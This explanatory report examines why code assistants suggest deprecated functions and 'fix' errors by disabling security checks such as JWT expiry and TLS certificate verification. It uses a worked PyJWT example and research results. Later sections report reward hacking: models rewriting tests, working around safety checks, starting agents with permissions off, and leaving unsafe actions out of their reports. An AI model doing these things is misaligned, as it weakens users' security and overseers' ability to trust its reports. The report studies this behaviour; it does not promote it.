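# Incorrect code suggestions from ChatGPT and other assistants: deprecated functions and fixes that switch off security checks

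## Deprecated functions, built-in checks and a worked example

A code assistant is a language model that people use to write or repair code. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Some assistants work in a chat window and some inside a programmer's editor. Agents can also run commands and edit files themselves. Much of the code that assistants produce works, but some of it looks right and is wrong. This section covers two such faults. In one, the assistant calls a function that the makers of a software library advise against using. In the other, a programmer reports an error, and the assistant gets rid of it by switching off the safety check that raised it.

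Some people attribute these faults to outdated training data, some to training that rewards an assistant for making error messages disappear, and others to the habits of the programmers whose code the models were trained on. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know how libraries change and what their checks are for.

### Libraries and deprecation

A library is ready-made code that other programs use. For example, the Python library Requests fetches web pages, and another, PyJWT, issues and checks login tokens. A program uses a library through its API, the functions and settings that the library offers. Removing a function breaks the programs that call it, so the library's makers deprecate it first. The function still works, but its makers advise against using it, often add a warning that appears when a program calls it, and usually plan to remove it later.

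Developers deprecate some functions for tidiness and others for security. Python's testing module had two names for the same test, `failUnless` and `assertTrue`. According to the Python documentation, the developers deprecated `failUnless` in version 3.1, released in 2009, and did not remove it until version 3.12, in 2023. The function `ssl.wrap_socket`, deprecated in version 3.7 for security reasons, opened encrypted connections without checking the server's name, and the release notes for 3.12 call any package that still uses it "broken and insecure".

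Python's developers deprecated `datetime.utcnow()` because programmers kept misunderstanding it. The function returns the current time in UTC, the world's reference time, but does not label it as UTC. Python programmers call a time without a time zone label "naive". Python core developer Paul Ganssle (2019), in *Stop using utcnow and utcfromtimestamp*, traced the problem to the move from Python 2 to Python 3. In Python 2, a naive time had no particular time zone, and operations that needed a definite moment, such as converting between zones, stopped with an error. In Python 3, the same operations assume that a naive time is in the machine's own time zone. Other parts of Python therefore read the UTC time from `utcnow()` as local time.

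For some years the developers only warned against the function, which was faster than its replacement and did no harm in programs that turned the result straight into text. In a 2023 forum thread, *Deprecating utcnow and utcfromtimestamp*, Ganssle wrote that he no longer thought this use important enough to keep such "attractive nuisances" in place. Python 3.12 deprecated the function. *Pending Removal in Future Versions*, a page in the Python documentation, lists it for removal but gives no date. The same list includes a logging function, `warn()`, which has been deprecated since version 3.3.

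A deprecated function gives the same results after deprecation as before, and replacing it takes work, so old code can stay in use for a very long time. One programmer in the forum thread objected that the recommended replacement for `utcnow()` returns a different kind of object, so somebody has to decide what to do at every place the old call appears. That programmer planned to audit about 300 packages that a company's code depended on. In another case from the thread, users of pip, Python's package installer, ran into errors after a change that removed `utcnow()`. Ganssle, who had made the change, attributed the errors to a rewrite of some date handling in the same patch, and found the removal easier overall than he had expected.

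### How a language model produces code

A language model writes text in small pieces, such as whole words, parts of words, brackets and line breaks. These pieces are called tokens, but from here on "token" means a login token, which is unrelated. At each step the model calculates a probability for every piece that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After `datetime.` in a Python program, for example, both `utcnow` and `now` are plausible continuations.

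Those probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a huge body of text, including public code, forum answers and documentation, and adjust its internal numbers so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. Later training uses other signals, such as human ratings or whether the code passes a test. In general, though, the model is likely to produce patterns that are common in its training text. The assistant doesn't check the library's current documentation or run the code unless it has a tool for doing so.

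Training data also end at a cutoff date. The ChatGPT of November 2022 could not have learned that `utcnow()` was deprecated, because Python's developers had not yet deprecated it. Its training data could have included Ganssle's 2019 article, alongside the many programs that called the function. A model with a later cutoff may have seen the deprecation notice, but it can still learn from the old programs. For example, an older edition of PyJWT's *Usage Examples* sets a token's expiry with `datetime.utcnow()`, while the newer edition uses a timezone-aware time, and both are online. Researchers have measured how often models choose the old form over the new one.

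### What a login token holds

When a user signs in to a website, the server often issues a JWT (JSON Web Token), which the user's browser or app sends with each later request in place of the password. The standard *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines the format. A signed JWT consists of three strings of characters joined by periods: a header that names the signing method, a set of claims, and a signature.

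The claims are short labeled statements. One example in the standard has an issuer (`iss`) called "joe", a claim that the user has administrator rights, and an expiry time (`exp`) of 1300819380. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, so this one falls on the evening of March 22, 2011. A token can also include its time of issue (`iat`) in the same format.

The server makes the signature by running the header, the claims and a secret key through a mathematical function. Nobody can in practice produce the right output without the key. When the token comes back, the server repeats the calculation on the header and claims it received and compares the result with the signature. The two will not match if anyone has changed even one character of the claims. Some signing methods use a private key for signing and a public key for checking, but the purpose is the same.

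The claims in a JWT look scrambled, but in the usual signed form they are only written in Base64url, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Decoding a token shows what it claims, but only verifying it establishes that the server issued it and that it is still valid. For this reason, Jones and colleagues warn against relying on a token's contents in any decision about trust unless cryptography protects them.

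PyJWT's `decode()` function reads tokens and, by default, verifies them. It checks the signature and raises `ExpiredSignatureError` if the token has expired. The current *Usage Examples* also explain how to turn these checks off. Setting `verify_exp` to false skips only the expiry check. Setting `verify_signature` to false skips both the signature check and the checks on the standard claims, which the *Usage Examples* call "generally ill-advised". A server that accepts tokens this way will accept forged ones.

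The expiry check limits the damage from a stolen token. Anyone who holds a token can use it, and checking the signature does not stop a thief, because the stolen token is genuine. If the token expires after 15 minutes, the thief can use it for 15 minutes at most. The standard requires a server to refuse a token from the moment it expires, but it does not require tokens to have an expiry time, and a token issued without one never expires. According to PyJWT's *API Reference*, the library checks the expiry claim, `exp`, only if it is present, unless the programmer has made it compulsory.

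### The TLS certificate check

TLS is the encryption used for web addresses that begin with "https". It stops outsiders from reading the traffic between a program and a server, but that is little use if the server belongs to an attacker, so the program also has to check the server's identity. The server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key, and shows that it holds the matching private key. The program checks that the certificate is in date, that it names the intended server, and that its signatures lead back to an authority the program already trusts.

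If a program skips the certificate check, an attacker on the network can present their own certificate and then read and alter all the traffic. The software company Astral gives this reason for flagging such programs in its code checker's rule *request-with-no-cert-validation (S501)*.

Requests checks a site's certificate by default. The library's *SSL Cert Verification* page demonstrates this with a site whose certificate was issued for a different name, and the request fails with an `SSLError`, as intended. Setting `verify=False` turns the check off, so the error disappears and the program accepts any certificate.

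The error often has an innocent cause. Many companies sign the certificates of their internal servers themselves, and outside programs don't trust the company's authority by default. The programmer can keep the check on by giving Requests a file with the certificates of the authorities to trust. GitHub's code scanner includes a rule, *Request without certificate validation*, that advises never using `verify=False`. *Validate certificates on HTTPS connections to avoid man-in-the-middle attacks*, from the open-source cloud project OpenStack, also marks the setting as incorrect in ordinary code, but would let the people who install the software choose their own level of risk.

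A single call can be both deprecated and insecure. The deprecated `ssl.wrap_socket` does not check the server's name, even when nobody has switched a check off. Its replacement, `create_default_context()`, has secure default settings.

### A token that expires before it is issued

The following example is constructed from the documented behavior of Python and PyJWT. It does not describe a real incident.

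A programmer wants login tokens that last 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. The server's clock is set to UTC+2, as it would be in Berlin in summer. The code reads:

```python
now = int(datetime.utcnow().timestamp())
claims = {"sub": "user-17", "iat": now, "exp": now + 900}
token = jwt.encode(claims, key, algorithm="HS256")
```

Suppose the server runs this at 12:00 UTC, when it is 14:00 in Berlin. `utcnow()` returns 12:00 with no time zone attached. `.timestamp()` then converts that time into seconds since 1970. According to the Python documentation, it treats a time with no time zone as local, so it interprets 12:00 as noon in Berlin, which is 10:00 UTC and two hours too early. Adding 900 seconds gives an expiry time of 10:15 UTC, so the token has already been expired for 1 hour and 45 minutes when it is issued. PyJWT raises `ExpiredSignatureError` the first time a user presents it.

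The same three lines behave differently on other machines.

| Server's time zone | `utcnow()` at 12:00 UTC | Moment `.timestamp()` gives | Expiry in the token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTC | 12:00 | 12:00 UTC | 12:15 UTC | Works as intended |
| UTC+2 (Berlin, summer) | 12:00 | 10:00 UTC | 10:15 UTC | Expired 1 h 45 min before issue |
| UTC−4 (New York, summer) | 12:00 | 16:00 UTC | 16:15 UTC | Expiry 4 h 15 min away instead of 15 min |

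The fault doesn't show on a machine set to UTC, so the code can pass every test there and then fail on a machine set to another time zone. In zones west of Greenwich, the computed time is too late rather than too early. In Ganssle's demonstration, on a computer set to New York time, it is 14,400 seconds (four hours) late. Unless something else in the token reveals the fault, a server with that setting accepts tokens for four hours too long and reports no error.

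The code is wrong because it calls `.timestamp()` on the result of `utcnow()`, which a reply in the forum thread describes as "totally invalid". Older official PyJWT examples also used `utcnow()`, but they passed the result straight to the library, which treats a naive time as UTC and gets the right answer. The added `.timestamp()` call is the only difference between the faulty code and one of those examples.

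**The insecure fix.** The programmer now pastes the error into a code assistant. Its text is "Signature has expired", which gives no hint of time zones and is misleading about the signature, which is perfectly good. One change makes the error go away at once:

```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"],
           options={"verify_exp": False})
```

This is an insecure fix, a change that removes an error by disabling or skipping a built-in check. Users can log in again, and any test that consists of logging in will pass, but the server no longer checks expiry times. Every token signed with the server's current key, including stolen tokens and those that expired before the change, now works until the key is replaced, which may not happen for years. The original fault also remains, and any other service that checks the same tokens correctly will still reject them.

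The line appears in PyJWT's own documentation, in a sample that shows how to fetch signing keys from a server and sets `verify_exp` to false. The sample's token was valid for only ten seconds in October 2019, so the code could not print its result with the expiry check on. Turning the check off is reasonable in a sample, but anyone who copies that setting into a login system gets a server that accepts expired tokens.

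**The right fix.** The programmer should correct the time and leave the check alone:

```python
now = int(datetime.now(timezone.utc).timestamp())
```

This time includes its time zone, so `.timestamp()` does not have to assume one and gives the same result on every machine. Python's deprecation warning recommends nearly the same code, but with the newer spelling `datetime.UTC`. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Fixes for datetime UTC warnings in Python*, found that this spelling made his tests fail on Python versions before 3.11, while `timezone.utc` worked on all the versions he supported.

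Even the right fix needs care in an older program. Python raises an error if code checks which of two times is earlier when one is aware and the other naive. Ganssle advises against a blanket search-and-replace because other code that receives the time may still expect a naive one. A programmer who corrects one line may therefore get an error elsewhere and have to correct that code too.

Some checks can be turned off with little loss of security. If the New York server also writes the issue time with the faulty code, that time is four hours in the future, and some versions of PyJWT reject the token because of it. The library's users have argued about this check for years. The maintainers removed it in version 1.5.0 and restored it in 2.6.0, and a complaint on the project's page, *Please stop validating that iat <= now by default*, points out that the JWT standard does not require it. One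 maintainer agreed to change it in a future major version. Turning off `verify_iat` gives up little protection, since the expiry check still applies, but in the New York case it would also suppress the only error that reveals the fault.

### When a clock allowance is legitimate

Allowing a small leeway on the expiry time is a milder way to stop an expiry error, and it is sometimes correct. No two computers' clocks agree exactly, so when one server issues a token and another checks it, a difference of a few seconds can make a good token look expired or look as if it comes from the future. The JWT standard therefore permits a leeway of "usually no more than a few minutes". PyJWT has a setting for it, and its documentation gives the example of a token that expires after 30 seconds but that a program sometimes processes slightly late. With a leeway of 10 seconds, the token is still valid after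 32 seconds.

Real systems stay within this range. Code from Docker's registry, which stores and distributes packaged software, allows 60 seconds. A working group of the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online identity, discussed wording that would require servers to accept issue times slightly in the future. *Require servers to allow for clock skew* records the proposed scale as "seconds or minutes".

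The constructed token would need far more leeway. Anything below 6,300 seconds, or 1 hour 45 minutes, has no effect, and only 7,200 seconds would give the token its full 15 minutes of life. The login system would then appear to work. But when Berlin's clocks go back to UTC+1 in autumn, the error in each token shrinks from two hours to one, and every token lasts 1 hour and 15 minutes. If somebody later corrects the time calculation but forgets to remove the leeway, tokens last 2 hours and 15 minutes. A discrepancy of whole hours almost always comes from a time zone, while clocks that drift apart usually differ by seconds.

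### The Stack Overflow ban

On December 5, 2022, five days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT, the volunteer moderators who were on Stack Overflow that weekend banned answers written with it from the site, where programmers answer one another's questions. In their original wording, which Willison (2022) quoted the next day, they explained that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good". The answers were also very easy to produce, and people were posting thousands of them. Many of these people didn't know enough to check the answers, and finding the mistakes took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject.

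The insecure fix above would have been hard to catch for the same reason. It is valid code, uses a real library setting, and does what the questioner asked. A contributor to the Python community's forum similarly complained, in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, that ChatGPT's answers have "the form of a good answer without necessarily having the substance".

The moderators called the ban temporary because they did not think a few volunteers had the right to impose a permanent rule. It was still in place in July 2026, when Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) forbade any use of generative AI in posts, even to reword an answer that a person had written. The moderators wrote that the average rate of correct answers was too low, but they gave no figure. Their evidence was the large number of posts that they and the other volunteers had been trying to check.

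## The view that the model's knowledge of libraries is out of date

The simplest explanation for a deprecated call is that the model learned it from old code. Its training text mixes programs written for many versions of the same library, and training does not produce a separate record of each version. A programmer's request for code usually does not include which version is current.

Changes to PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, show how correct code becomes misleading training data. Its function `torch.gels` solved least-squares problems, such as finding the line that best fits a set of points. In August 2019 the developers deprecated it in favor of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A tutorial that used `torch.lstsq` was correct for those 22 months, but a model trained on it now learns the wrong name.

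Old code also survives in copies. The Stack v2, an open training set that *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined, has more than 3 billion files. About 17% of them are copies of code that has a newer version, according to a finding quoted by Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*

### How Wang and colleagues measured deprecated calls

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the first study of deprecated calls in code completion, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. They read the documentation and change logs for versions of eight Python libraries released after January 2019, and listed deprecated functions with their replacements. They then searched public repositories for code that called either one. This left 145 pairs, with 9,022 excerpts that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement.

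The researchers cut off each excerpt just before the line with the call and asked a model to write the next line. Seven models, each old by 2026 standards, completed all 28,125 prompts: CodeGen in three sizes, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, from the family of models behind the first ChatGPT.

The study has two measures. A completion is "plausible" if it calls either the old function or its replacement, and API usage plausibility is the share of all completions that do so. The deprecated usage rate is the share of plausible completions that call the old function:

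deprecated usage rate = old calls ÷ (old calls + new calls)

These are the results for GPT-3.5. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Plausible completions | Deprecated usage rate | Old calls (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that called the old function | 9,022 | 11.9% | 85.7% | 920 |
| Code that called the replacement | 19,103 | 13.8% | 17.8% | 470 |
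| All | 28,125 | 13.2% | 37.4% | 1,390 |

The other six models had overall rates between 24.9% and 34.4%. The largest of the three CodeGen models had a higher rate (34.2%) than the smallest (24.9%).

The 37.4% covers only GPT-3.5's plausible completions, though Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, describe it as the share of the model's API calls that were deprecated. Deprecated calls appear in about 5% of all 28,125 completions. Most of the others called neither the deprecated function nor its replacement, and Wang and colleagues did not count those as errors because programmers can often write the same step in several ways.

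### The effect of the surrounding code

The overall rate of deprecated suggestions also depends on the mix of prompts. The search for code found about twice as many excerpts with the replacement as with the old function. GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% with equal numbers of each, and about 24% if one excerpt in ten had contained the old function. A programmer maintaining an old program can therefore expect many more deprecated suggestions than one working on recent code, even with the same assistant.

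All seven models showed this pattern, with deprecated usage rates of 70% to 90% on prompts from old code and 9% to 18% on prompts from newer code. So when a model called either function of a pair, it usually called the one the original programmer had used. Some of this may be recall, because the excerpts came from public repositories that could have been in the training data.

The code above the missing line could also influence the models' suggestions. To measure how much this code differed between old and new calls, Wang and colleagues compared the names of variables and functions in the excerpts for each pair. They divided the number of names that appeared in both old and new code by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.266, so the code around old calls usually differed considerably from the code around new ones.

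Even when the code came from a program that used the replacement, GPT-3.5 chose the old function in 17.8% of its plausible completions. This is better evidence for the knowledge explanation than the 85.7% for old code, because a model that continues old code in an old style may only be matching what is there, which is sometimes what the programmer needs.

### The test of probabilities

Wang and colleagues also measured the probabilities behind these choices in the six open models, which they could not do for GPT-3.5. They gave a model the prompt and then the old function's name, one piece at a time, and recorded the probability that the model had assigned to each piece. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole name (the researchers added their logarithms, which is equivalent). They then did the same with the replacement's name.

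All six models gave the old names a significantly higher probability on prompts from old code, but favored the replacements on prompts from newer code. The method favors shorter names, such as `torch.lstsq` over `torch.linalg.lstsq`, because each extra piece of a name multiplies its probability by at most one. But length cannot explain why the preference reversed, since the same pairs of names appear in both groups.

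So the models had learned many of the new functions as well as the old ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that models write deprecated calls because the training text contains both forms, and because a model writing code has no information about deprecation to weigh against its learned probabilities. The test supports the first cause more directly than the second, since it measured which name a model was more likely to write. A model that tends to write the old name might still answer correctly when asked whether that function is deprecated.

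In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model given the same lines of code five times called the deprecated `torch.norm` once, its replacement `torch.linalg.norm` once, and other functions three times. Liu and colleagues reused the 145 pairs to study ways of removing old calls from three small open models. For each model, they found more than 2,000 prompts that led it to produce the old call at least once in five tries, even though all the prompts came from code that used the replacement.

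### Functions that only moved

Some replacements are harder to get right than others. In version 1.9, PyTorch's developers moved many linear algebra functions from the `torch` package to `torch.linalg`. For example, `torch.lstsq` became `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The function does the same job under either name, and programs prepare their data for it in much the same way, so the lines above the call give the model little help in choosing between the two.

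If this is right, deprecated calls should be more common in libraries where old and new code look alike. Wang and colleagues compared each library's overlap in names with its deprecated usage rate. In the table below, the rates are approximate ranges across the seven models, and the share of old prompts is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Library | Pairs | Prompts from old code | Overlap in names | Deprecated usage rate |
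|---|---|---|---|---|
| seaborn | 3 | 40% | 0.054 | 20–60% |
| NumPy | 3 | 16% | 0.056 | under 20% |
| scikit-learn | 18 | 45% | 0.060 | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 57 | 24% | 0.078 | under 25% |
| SciPy | 4 | 14% | 0.094 | 30–50% |
| PyTorch | 21 | 42% | 0.126 | 50–70% |
| Pandas | 10 | 50% | 0.193 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 29 | 61% | 0.672 | 40–100% |

The rates tend to rise with the overlap, but there are only eight libraries, and seaborn has the lowest overlap without having a low rate. The mix of prompts also differs between libraries. A larger share of old code would by itself give PyTorch a higher rate than NumPy, but it cannot explain all the differences, since scikit-learn had a large share of old prompts and a low rate, while SciPy had the smallest share and a fairly high rate.

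### Newer models and changed functions

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their roughly 124,000 questions cover 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Depending on the task, the model filled in a missing call in real code, named a function from a description, or listed all the parameters (inputs) that a function accepts in a given version of the library.

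The researchers separated functions that had stayed the same in every version from those that developers had added, removed or changed. Accuracy on unchanged functions was nearly the same for every version of a library, but accuracy on the others fell as the versions got newer. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on unchanged functions and 86.1% on the rest, while Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model averaged 80.2% and 68.9%. For GPT-5.1 on PyTorch, the gap between the two groups grew from 7.5 percentage points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest.

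In the task with missing calls, Cipollone and colleagues first added a description of what the call should do, with the function's name removed, and accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points. They then added the version number and found no measurable further gain. This suggests that the lack of a version number was not the only cause of the assistant's errors.

This result rules out the simplest form of the knowledge explanation but fits a stronger one. A version number helps a model only if the model has learned which functions and parameters belong to that version. It helps little if training has blended the versions together. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem either. In a further test on PyTorch, giving the version number to three models that reasoned before answering improved their scores on changed functions by only 1.7 to 2.8 points.

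The models were also poor at detecting when they needed to look something up. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 questions about PyTorch, each naming the version, and it never used the tool. An old function that still works raises no error, so an assistant can write an outdated call without any sign that it should check the documentation.

The study also found that models rarely called functions that existed in other versions of a library but not in the requested one. Such calls made up no more than 2.5% of answers for any model and library. Most wrong answers named a different function that did exist in the requested version, or one that had never existed. The low figure doesn't show that newer models have stopped making deprecated calls, so it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues. A deprecated function usually still exists, and if it was still in the documentation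 for the requested version, LibEvoBench counted a call to it as a wrong choice among existing functions, not as a confusion of versions.

Outdated parameters were more common. When models listed the parameters of functions that had changed, about 4% to 14% of the parameters belonged to a different version. In real code the share was below 3%, partly because a program rarely needs every parameter and the models could leave out the ones they predicted with less confidence.

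### Training cutoffs and the weight of old code

More recent training data did not remove the problem in a test by Cipollone and colleagues, who compared the release date of each library version with each model's training cutoff. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every version in the test, yet they still did worse on changed functions, and the gap grew toward the newest versions. For models with earlier cutoffs, accuracy on changed functions fell by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it.

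The cutoff therefore explains only part of the problem. The researchers attribute the rest to how much code used each version by the time the model was trained. A new release has almost no such code, while a popular older one has years of programs, tutorials and forum answers written for it. The researchers did not count this code, but inferred its role because the cutoff alone could not explain the results.

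*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a study of version numbers. The researchers gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each library they used. Depending on the model, the typical version named was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff. For GPT-5.4 the lag was about 16 months. A Qwen3.5 model had the longest lag and also the latest cutoff, January 2026, although the researchers had to get that date by asking the model itself.

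The models also tended to name the same old versions. Requests has had more than 50 releases, but three quarters of the version numbers the models gave for it were 2.31.0. Many of the versions they named had known security flaws, and depending on the model, 72% to 91% of those flaws were public before its training cutoff. The warnings could have been in the training text, but the many files that named the old version evidently outweighed them. *YUL* (2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents, which recall outdated versions when no attacker is involved.

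The strongest evidence that training text causes particular errors would come from comparing code that a model has seen with code that it has not. Few companies publish their training data, but StarCoder2's is public, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested that model and two others trained on the Stack v2. They took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, along with their later corrections, and checked which version of each line appeared in the training set. They then had the models complete the code that came before each bug.

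The models reproduced a bug most often when the training set contained only the buggy line, but they did little better at producing the correction when it contained only the corrected line. They wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group, even when the training set contained neither line. These were ordinary bugs, not deprecated calls, so they are only indirect evidence about outdated knowledge of libraries. The results support the claim that models repeat faults from their training text, but also suggest that adding corrected code may not be enough to stop the models from repeating them.

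### When the model knows about the check

Outdated knowledge can explain some insecure code. A model may suggest the insecure `ssl.wrap_socket` because the old programs it learned from used it. Outdated knowledge is a much weaker explanation for an insecure fix such as `verify_exp: False`, because that setting is current and the assistant has to add it to turn off a default check.

The check also seems to be part of models' knowledge. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared models' code for verifying JWTs with answers from Stack Overflow and found that the models' code checked the expiry time by default, while the human answers often omitted this check.

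The same gap between knowledge and use appears in broader security tests. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models 6,382 questions about established rules for secure programming and compared the answers with the models' code. The models scored far above chance on the questions but often failed to apply the same rules in their code. Still, models that did better on the questions also tended to write more secure code.

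In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 provably vulnerable programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Being asked for a review may have led them to expect a flaw, so the result would be more informative if we also knew how often they wrongly flag secure code. Still, if a model can identify a flaw in its own code, it probably didn't introduce that flaw through lack of knowledge.

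Some models mention security in their reasoning and then write insecure code. *SecReason* (2026) examined the reasoning that six models produced before their answers. On one set of tasks, the reasoning mentioned security terms for between 17% and 67% of the insecure programs, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than the reviews, because a model can mention a term without identifying the flaw.

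Someone who favors the knowledge explanation could reply that the assistant lacks a different piece of information. In the login token example, it may know what the expiry check is for but not that the server's clock is set to Berlin time, which may well be why it fails to find the real fault. But newer training text would not tell it how one company has set its clock, and it could ask the programmer or suggest printing the two times before turning off the check.

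## The view that the assistant is trying to make the error message go away

A programmer who pastes an error into a chat window usually wants the error to stop. In the login token example, setting `verify_exp` to false stops it in one line. According to the second explanation, the assistant may have learned what the expiry check is for, but training has made it likely to produce whatever removes the error, and turning off the check is often the shortest way to do that. "Trying" is shorthand for this tendency, whether or not the model has desires.

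This view would explain cases that outdated knowledge explains poorly, such as when the assistant adds a setting that is still current. It would also explain why a model can write a flaw into its own program but find it when asked to review the code.

### Scoring code by its tests

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For code, a simple score is the share of tests that the program passes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the open-source agent DeepSWE as an example of training that rewards passing tests.

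Suppose a login system's only test is whether a user can sign in. The correct fix and an insecure fix that turns off the token expiry check both pass, so they get the same score. If the assistant leaves the check on and asks how the server's clock is set, it doesn't pass. Training on this score doesn't favor the correct fix over the insecure one, and it tends to favor either fix over asking a question. A second test could distinguish the two fixes by checking that the server rejects an expired token, but someone has to write it.

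Some researchers add security to the score. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses this formula:

reward = 0.6 × test score + 0.4 × security score

The test score is the share of tests passed, and the security score comes from Bandit, a program that scans Python code for known insecure patterns. Both run from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to the login example, using illustrative scores that do not come from the paper.

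| Answer | Test score | Security score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right fix | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Insecure fix that the scanner misses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Insecure fix with the worst security score | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Check left on, error not fixed | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

With these weights, the insecure fix scores higher than an honest failure even when the scanner gives it the worst possible score. *SecureCodeRL* proposes, for other reasons, giving partial credit to programs that fail their tests, which would narrow the gap. In the paper's pilot run, Bandit found no problems in any of the generated programs, so the security score was always 1 and could not have affected the comparison.

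A model can also learn to raise its security score without writing more secure code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models on a test score combined with various security scores. One security score came from a static analyzer and another from a model trained to rate code. With the smaller model, both scores kept rising during training while its performance fell on tasks it had not trained on. Averaging the two scores did not solve the problem, but adding a score based on running the code helped.

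These papers show that the choice of score matters and that a poor one can misdirect training, but not how OpenAI or its competitors score code, which the companies publish little about.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (February 2025), the clearest statement from a developer, reports that the model sometimes wrote code that returned the exact values a test expected instead of solving the problem, and sometimes changed the test. It usually did so only after several general solutions had failed. Anthropic attributed the behavior to "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated monitoring of the training transcripts caught it, and Anthropic reduced it before release.

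Changing a test resembles an insecure fix, since both remove the error message without fixing its cause. The model also changed tests after repeated failures, as this explanation would predict. But a test in a training exercise is different from a library's security check, and the system card does not report that the model disabled any security checks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on a later model, describes that model running the same code repeatedly to get a better measurement. The model's notes included the words "same code, lucky measurement".

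A more direct test is to train a model on tasks that reward cheating and compare it with the original. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) did this with a large Claude model and 80 training environments. In simulations, the trained model took harmful, unauthorized actions to succeed at its tasks, including cyberattacks, which the original model never made. This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can spread beyond the training tasks. However, the researchers chose environments they knew were open to cheating, and the trained model appeared well behaved in evaluations with no clear grader. It is unclear whether a programmer's request to fix an error resembles a graded task.

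Such behavior seems rare in normal use, at least in Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety checks or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Internal monitoring found this in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The share of tasks affected could be higher, because a long task can involve many completions.

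### Answers that people like

Human ratings could have a similar effect. A rater comparing two answers may prefer the one that makes the code run over one with a question about time zones, especially if the rater doesn't check what the fix removed. Anthropic pays workers to choose between answers, according to the same system card, but that alone does not show that these workers favor answers that disable checks.

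The evidence for this part of the argument is thin. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs, who gave nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude some Python code that referred to a column missing from a data table. Rewriting the code cannot supply the missing data, so a useful answer has to point out that the column is missing. GPT-4 succeeded in all 10 trials and GPT-4.1 in 9, while GPT-5 produced a plausible but incorrect solution every time.

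Twiss hypothesizes that newer models learned from whether users accepted their suggestions, and that inexperienced users accepted code that merely ran. That would explain the result, but so would other differences between the models. The experiment also used only one task, and no security checks were turned off in it.

### Harmless errors and unsafe responses

In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University tested how agents react to harmless errors in everyday tasks. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or analyzing data at a web address. The agents ran inside a software container that simulated seven kinds of error, including a missing file, library or web page. No attacker was involved, and none of the requests was harmful.

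The researchers use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behavior in response to such an error. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent showed at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity. Agents left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports to the user. Some of the omitted behaviors were only plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviors they had carried out.

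In 406 successful runs of the same tasks without a simulated error, the researchers found one unsafe behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. Errors typically made the agents take two to three times as many steps, and runs with unsafe behavior were longer on average than those without it.

The rate of unsafe behavior varied widely with the type of error. It was 92% of runs when a website refused further requests, 70% when a web page was missing, and 11% when a Python script needed a library that did not exist. The missing library is the closest of these to an everyday programming error, so the overall rate of 65% is a poor estimate of how often a code assistant will respond unsafely to such errors.

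### Skipping the certificate check for a missing page

One category in the study, "transport security weakening", closely matches the insecure fixes in this report. It covers turning off the TLS certificate check while fetching something from the web, and also falling back from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one. Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 in four agent programs, which supply the model with instructions and tools and carry out its commands. These are the numbers of runs with such behavior for two of the errors:

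| Agent program | Missing page (120 runs each) | Too many requests (18 runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 37 (31%) | 13 (72%) |
| Codex | 3 (3%) | 2 (11%) |
| HAL | 4 (3%) | 6 (33%) |
| Magentic-One | 26 (22%) | 3 (17%) |

A "page not found" reply means that the server answered and has no such page. Skipping the certificate check cannot make the page exist, so the agent gives up protection for no benefit. The agent's behavior looks more like trying one thing after another until the error stops than like acting on a mistaken belief about certificates.

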